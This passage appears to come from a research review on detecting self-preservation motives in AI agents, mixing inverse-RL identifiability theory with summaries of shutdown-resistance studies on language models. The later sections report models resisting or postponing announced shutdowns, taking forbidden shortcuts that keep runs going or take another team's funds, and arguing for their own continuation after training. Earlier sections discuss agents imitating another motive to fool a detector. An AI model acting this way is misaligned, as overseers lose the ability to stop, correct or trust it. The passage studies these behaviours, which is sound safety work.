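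Altman then applied the fitted model, without retraining it, to agents in a corridor 50 cells long with a safe zone at one end and a deadly zone at the other. The recordings had the same seven numbers per step. Survival-seeking agents averaged 2.225, instrumental agents 2.260 and random agents 2.257. Altman describes the gap of −0.035 between the first two as near zero and counts the result as a failure to generalize.

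The gap is small, but scores also vary little within each class (the standard deviation is 0.020 for survival-seeking agents and 0.006 for instrumental ones), so the model appears to have separated the two types again, this time in the opposite order. Survival-seeking agents score higher than instrumental ones on a board but lower in a corridor, so the score probably reflects how they move in each place. All three averages also exceed the 1.97 threshold, so the entropy test alone would have labeled typical agents of every class as Type A.

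In counterfactual tests, Altman changed the environment to put agents under threat of shutdown and measured how far the distribution of hidden-unit states moved from its original form, in one window before the event and one after. In the earlier window, the average change was 0.474 for Type A, 0.356 for Type B and 0.558 for random agents. Random agents pursue nothing, yet they produced the largest change, so a large change is not a sign of a motive to survive. Altman treats these figures as descriptive, partly because the ratio meant to detect anticipation of shutdown was numerically unstable. The tests measure changes in the fitted model, not what an agent would give up to avoid shutdown.

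### The detector sees only behavior

The detector computes its score using only a recording of the agent. If Type A and Type B agents produced each recording equally often, they would also receive each score equally often, and the detector could do no better than chance. Its perfect accuracy therefore means that the two types behaved differently. Altman describes the protocol as moving beyond behavior to hidden structure, but the hidden units are part of the model fitted to the recordings, not part of the agent.

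Counting the steps an agent spends near the goal might be enough to tell the types apart, because by the definitions only a Type B agent has a reason to go to the goal cell. The recording includes both the reward and the distance to the goal, but Altman's comparisons do not include such a count.

A fairer test would use the case that motivates the protocol, in which the agents behave alike, as the two types would on the platform with the pit. Their recordings would differ only by chance, so the detector should fail.

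A weaker version of Altman's claim is reasonable. Two types of agent may differ in ways that a person watching them would miss but a statistical model might detect. The protocol would then be a more sensitive way to monitor behavior.

### Why one environment may not be enough

There is better support for Altman's premise in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that receive a bonus for keeping their actions varied, as the lunar landing agents did. Such an agent takes every action with some probability. They proved that even complete knowledge of these probabilities in one environment reveals nothing about how much the agent values each state. For any set of values v, there is a reward function that produces exactly the same behavior:

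reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the bonus.

Suppose an agent on a platform can stay or jump into a pit, which ends the episode and has value 0. It stays 90 percent of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, each row of the table fully explains this behavior. The last column shows how the agent would respond if the experimenter changed the platform so that staying also ended the episode half the time, and the agent knew this.

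| Value of being on the platform | Reward for staying | Reward for jumping | Stays, original platform | Stays, changed platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 7.70 | 90% | 3% |
| 2.30 | 0.12 | 0 | 90% | 64% |
| 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 90% | 90% |

The first agent has a lot to gain by continuing, but jumping is also well rewarded, so it jumps once staying becomes risky. The third expects to gain nothing by continuing and stays only because jumping is penalized. No recording from the original platform, however long, could distinguish these two agents, but a short one from the changed platform could.

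Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Observing the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant added everywhere. The constant does not matter here because it is also added to the terminal state's reward, so setting that reward to 0 determines the constant. Altman is therefore right that passive observation can leave the motive undetermined, but that conclusion does not extend to experiments that change the environment.

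### Finding the reward by rebuilding the maze

An experimenter can also choose which changes to make. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a location x. The agent may want only x, or it may also want a location y that lies on some of these paths. Moving the walls can reveal whether it wants y and how much. For instance, the agent might go to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

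They proved that an experimenter who fully controls where actions lead can recover the reward of every state to any chosen precision, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The method first finds the best and worst states. For each other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. This works like an indifference price, with odds in place of payments. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

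Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could change a 10-by-10 board only by adding walls. One cell gave a reward of 10, five gave 1, and the rest gave nothing. The figures below are the largest error in any cell's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One, using the best of many mazes and settings | Above 5 |
| 25, chosen at random | 0.97 |
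| 25, each chosen to be informative given the earlier results | 0.27 |

The simulated agent behaved optimally in every new maze. A trained network might not, and its mistakes would look like preferences. This method would have led to very misleading conclusions about the preferences of the agents that ran into walls after the lava moved by one cell.

### When the agent may not be rational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem can be. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behavior. If nothing is known about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behavior, and observing more environments does not necessarily help. An agent that stays away from a pit could have any of these combinations:

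- a reward for surviving and a planner that pursues reward;
- a reward for dying and a planner that always does the opposite of what the reward favors;
- no reward at all and a planner that produces the same behavior whatever the reward is.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the second combination is about as simple as the first, and the third may be simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions that cannot come from the behavior alone.

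They are mainly concerned with a machine that infers what humans want and acts on it, where confusing a reward with its opposite would be disastrous. But the first two combinations predict the same response to an off switch, because an agent that wants to die but always does the opposite of what it wants will resist shutdown just as firmly as one that wants to live.

The third combination matters more here because it is pure learned avoidance. An experimenter who can set the reward has an advantage over someone who only observes, because such a planner will behave the same way when the reward for each step changes from 1 to −1. The experimenter still has to make some assumptions. For example, a test of termination avoidance must assume that an agent that responds sensibly to the new reward when choosing between two paths has not become irrational only at the edge of the pit. This assumption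 is much weaker than perfect rationality, and the experimenter can check part of it.

### Agents that imitate the other type

An agent that recognizes a test could act as though it had a different motive. In his mimicry results, Altman counts agents wrongly labeled as Type A. The more worrying case for safety is a Type A agent that passes as Type B, and he reports no separate test of it. On his board, such an agent could walk to the goal like a Type B agent and lose little or no survival time.

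Changing the payoff makes it harder for an intrinsic agent to imitate an instrumental one. If an instrumental agent would step into the pit for a payoff of 12 and an intrinsic agent would demand 15, the intrinsic agent can hide its motive only by accepting 12 and being terminated. If termination is real and final, hiding the motive no longer helps the agent survive. The test loses this protection against imitation if the agent cares about something that outlasts the episode, such as whether its developers keep its weights. Such an agent could end every test episode on request and still resist deletion.

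Game-playing agents that know only their game are unlikely to do this, but language models can sometimes recognize a test. The two studies behind Uuk and colleagues' rating for self-preservation both examined how models reacted to an immediate and obvious threat. Uuk and colleagues note that neither study looked for subtler forms of self-preservation, such as concealing a capability.

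## Language-model agents under changed instructions and shutdown mechanisms

Language models are the easiest agents to test for transfer, because an experimenter can tell them about a new switch or a changed payoff. Several groups have done this with language-model agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

### A task interrupted by an announced shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), of the AI safety organization Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message stated that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer further problems. The shutdown mechanism was new to the models, because only this message mentioned it.

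ScienceAlert reports that eight of the thirteen models interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when their instructions didn't mention it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never did. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials, according to Thorstad.

The researchers then kept the task and changed the instructions. Telling the models in the user's prompt to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5. Grok 4 responded less readily:

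| Instruction to Grok 4 | Resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |

The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, which models should rank above a user's messages. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown there made most of the tested models more likely to resist. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent but doesn't mention this move, which makes firmer wording seem to have backfired. When the instruction was in the user's prompt, the firmest wording almost eliminated resistance.

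If a model's goal is to follow its instructions, an instruction to allow shutdown also makes continuing a failure, which resembles reversing the sign of a reward. Given this instruction, o3 and GPT-5 behaved as instrumental self-preservation predicts, whereas a strong intrinsic motive would have kept them resisting. A weak intrinsic motive could have been outweighed, just as the agent with a small bonus for continuing jumped off the platform once it lost a point for each step. Grok 4's results are harder to explain, since neither a wish to continue nor a wish to finish the task should depend on which part of the prompt contains the instruction.

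Schlatter and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to prioritize completing tasks over following instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the sentence "You will never run again" made resistance more likely. A motive to survive would explain this effect, but the researchers suggest that the dramatic wording leads models to infer that the situation is fictional. They do not think this inference can be the whole explanation.

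### Making the priority clear

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested whether unclear instructions had caused the resistance. In their version of the task, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would prevent it from finishing. They counted a model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, triggering the shutdown. Saving its work first counted as a failure, so their rates are based on a stricter standard than those of Schlatter and colleagues.

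| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | Not reported |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% | Not reported |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% | 100% |
| First instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% | 100% |

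Gemini's figures come from 1,000 runs per condition, and those for the other two models from 500 runs each. The clarified instructions gave shutdown priority. They also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the earlier failures were therefore misunderstandings about how to comply.

The last condition changes what the model gains by resisting shutdown, not the priority of its instructions. Once the model has submitted its answers, it has no task left to protect, so any instrumental motive based on the task disappears, while an intrinsic motive should be as strong as before. If Gemini's true rate of resistance here were 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 runs would be only about 5 percent. But the request to shut down is an instruction, and a weak intrinsic motive might never outweigh it. A more sensitive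 test would give no instruction either way and let the model choose between stopping and staying on with nothing to do.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda infer that ambiguous instructions explain the original resistance better than a survival drive does. They see the case as a warning about accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. They do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they found that Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective than their own, even in their version of the task. They say a mild preference for self-preservation could still exist, but this task is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

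Rajamanoharan and Nanda meant the condition about replacement to raise the stakes. Thorstad treats the same message as giving the models a reason for the shutdown, which might make them more willing to comply. If it did both, the effects could have canceled out, so full compliance is weaker evidence against self-preservation than it first appears.

Commenters on the post disagreed about what the results leave open. One said that a model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has a choice. This commenter thought that the first reason, together with instruction-following, explained everything observed. Another replied that the first reason is the dangerous one, because a model that works out for each new goal that it needs to keep running would behave much like a model with a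 general tendency to preserve itself. The first commenter answered that if prompts determine a model's goals, a prompt can also include an instruction to put shutdown first.

They disagree more about control than about motive. Both kinds would count as general self-preservation if the model represents what shutdown would cut off, but they differ in whether a sentence in the prompt can remove the behavior. A third commenter suggested testing this with a goal that conflicts with shutdown and comes from training, so that changing the task instructions would not remove the goal.

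### Shutdown requests inserted into recorded work

A single math task shows little about how a model behaves in other work. *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, describes a way to turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the recording off at some point, insert a shutdown request, and see what the model under test does next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' sessions with a coding agent). Seven models faced six requests at ten points in each recording, for a planned total of 63,000 tests:

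- a direct instruction to stop;
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer;
- a production failure that requires the agent's computing resources;
- a scheduled shutdown;
- a cancellation of the task, whose results nobody will use;
- a warning that the agent has used 95 percent of its token budget, its allowance of text.

A model might refuse a request because it looks fake, so each request carried a digital signature, and the model could use the test software to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. The model could then stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

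Another set of runs left out the signature and the check. Scoring differs between the two sets because a reply with neither a decision nor further work counts as non-compliance only in the runs without the check. The last two columns avoid this difference by giving the share of all replies in which the agent did not stop.

| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-bench | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, with check | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, no check |
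|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 26% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 29% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 23% |

With the check, most rates of failing to stop are low, but a model's rate in one collection is a poor guide to its rate in another. Qwen's rate was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, although differences in interface and scoring may explain part of the gap. On Terminal-Bench, six of the seven models had higher rates without the check than with it. DeepSeek was the exception, largely because 20 percent of its replies with the check contained neither a decision nor any work. Those replies may reflect trouble following the procedure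 rather than resistance to stopping.

A model that rarely resists a genuine shutdown may simply obey any text that tells it to stop. The researchers hid fake requests to stop in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, 32 for each model, again without a signature check. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Grok for 15 and Qwen for none.

*ShutdownMod* mainly tests how models respond to a new mechanism, since they learn about the stop command from their instructions. The cancellation request is close to a payoff test, because it makes the remaining work worthless while still ending the agent's activity. A model that resists shutdown to finish its task should therefore accept cancellation more readily than a scheduled shutdown, while one that values continuing for its own sake should not. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi's non-compliance rate was 11.3 percent for scheduled shutdowns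 and zero for cancellations. The corresponding rates were 16.8 and 2.3 percent for Qwen, and 11.0 and 5.6 percent for DeepSeek.

Cancellation had the lowest resistance rate of the six requests in all three collections, but the requests differ in other ways too. Without the signature check, models resisted the overseer's emergency halt even less than they resisted cancellation, although the halt did not make their work worthless. Apparent authority therefore seems to matter too.

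A separate model labeled the reason that each non-compliant reply gave:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Accepts the request, but chooses to postpone | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| No reason given | 52% | 24% | 9% |

None of the labels covers a wish to keep running, so a reply that gave only that reason would probably have been left unclassified. Unclassified replies made up 8 percent of non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, or about 0.3 percent of all replies there. Openly stated self-preservation was therefore probably rare, although a stated reason may not be the real one.

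Doubts about the sender do not explain all of the non-compliance either. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of non-compliant replies came after the model had asked for a check and received confirmation that the request was genuine. For example, Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its finished fix was still "unsubmitted".

The tests measure only whether a model complies with a request it has received, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. All the goals came from the prompt, so the results do not show what a model would do for a goal it had acquired in training.

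### Shortcuts that stop being useful

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the payoff more systematically in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts would keep a machine or a training run going past a planned shutdown, while others involved taking another team's funds or using another account. They ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, without retraining the models.

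The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, with rates of about 17 percent each, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The version of the task made a large difference:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
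| Rules vague, official procedure works | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows come closest to a payoff test. Permission stayed the same, but the models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped with the task. If they had been acting out of habit, or had valued what the shortcut secured for its own sake, they would have kept taking it. Describing the task as critical did not change how often they took it.

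This is good evidence that the behavior is instrumental, but only indirect evidence about self-preservation. Most of the shortcuts had nothing to do with the agent's own continuation, and the training run that some agents could protect was not their own. The benchmark also removes the benefit but has no version in which continuing would harm the agent's goal.

In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, or offering an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18. As in the math task, a small change to the situation prevented much, but not all, of the behavior.

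### Weighing the explanations

Unclear instructions account for much of the resistance in the math task. Thorstad gives this as one of four reasons for caution about the Schlatter results. The others are that the task involved no significant harm, that it was one task in one study, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The last point holds only after the models were told to allow shutdown. Before that, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Unclear instructions also cannot explain why some models postponed a shutdown they had confirmed was genuine.

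*Finishing the task* is the best-supported explanation. Resistance disappeared when the shutdown came after the work, it was lowest when someone had canceled the work, and models rarely took a shortcut that did not help them. These results are evidence against a fixed habit of continuing. They do not fully establish instrumental self-preservation, because a model may have learned from its training text that people stop working on canceled tasks. It could then respond to the word "canceled" without representing what shutdown would interrupt.

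Text about AI systems could also teach a model to resist. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on example answers that treated their continued operation as worth preserving. One answer to "Are you alive?" said that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another model then talked with the trained models about situations such as shutdown, replacement and migration, and a judge scored their replies for self-preservation. Example answers that gave the model a personal stake in continuing had the strongest effect. In one conversation, a model playing a help-desk assistant argued for keeping itself available during a migration, even though the user kept asking only for a short incident note.

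The researchers retrained the models before testing them, so the experiment shows what training can produce rather than what existing models have. It also shows that learning from text and general self-preservation are compatible explanations, since a model could pick up a concern for its own continuation from text and then apply it to many kinds of shutdown. Ordinary training may have a similar effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaire results from Perez and colleagues (2023), in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

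*Recognizing the test* can make a model more or less likely to comply with shutdown. A model that treats the task as a puzzle may see the shutdown as an obstacle to overcome, while one that infers its safety is being graded may comply for that reason. Google DeepMind found signs of the puzzle interpretation in Gemini's written reasoning. In 33 percent of the runs in which Gemini did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When Gemini was instructed in advance to allow shutdown, there were fewer noncompliant runs, but 89 percent of them included this suspicion. It is unclear how much the suspicion contributed to noncompliance without the same figure for runs in which Gemini complied.

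Signs of the second are rarer. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 transcripts (0.65 percent) in which a model clearly mentioned being tested, and it took the shortcut in only one of them. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *ShutdownMod* used two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation, but did not measure whether the tested models recognized the test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same judges gave transcripts of real use an average of 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial than ordinary work. Four models never resisted in those tests, which makes it less likely that they complied elsewhere only because they had recognized an evaluation.

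*General self-preservation* remains possible, but none of these results requires it to be intrinsic. The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues bases its "weakly plausible" rating on two other studies, by Lynch and colleagues and by Greenblatt and colleagues, and does not rate the Schlatter experiments. The reviewers advised caution about both studies on every measure of validity they used. In the Lynch study, a harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, and models sometimes justified it by citing their value to the organization. In the Greenblatt study, models acted to protect their existing preferences from retraining, but this behavior dropped sharply when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. Role-playing or instruction-following could explain either result.

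Nearly all of this evidence is consistent with a weak intrinsic motive that clear instructions override. These studies could not measure such a motive because none of them rewarded the models for stopping or penalized them for continuing. The point-trading experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues and by Cullen and colleagues came closer to measuring it.
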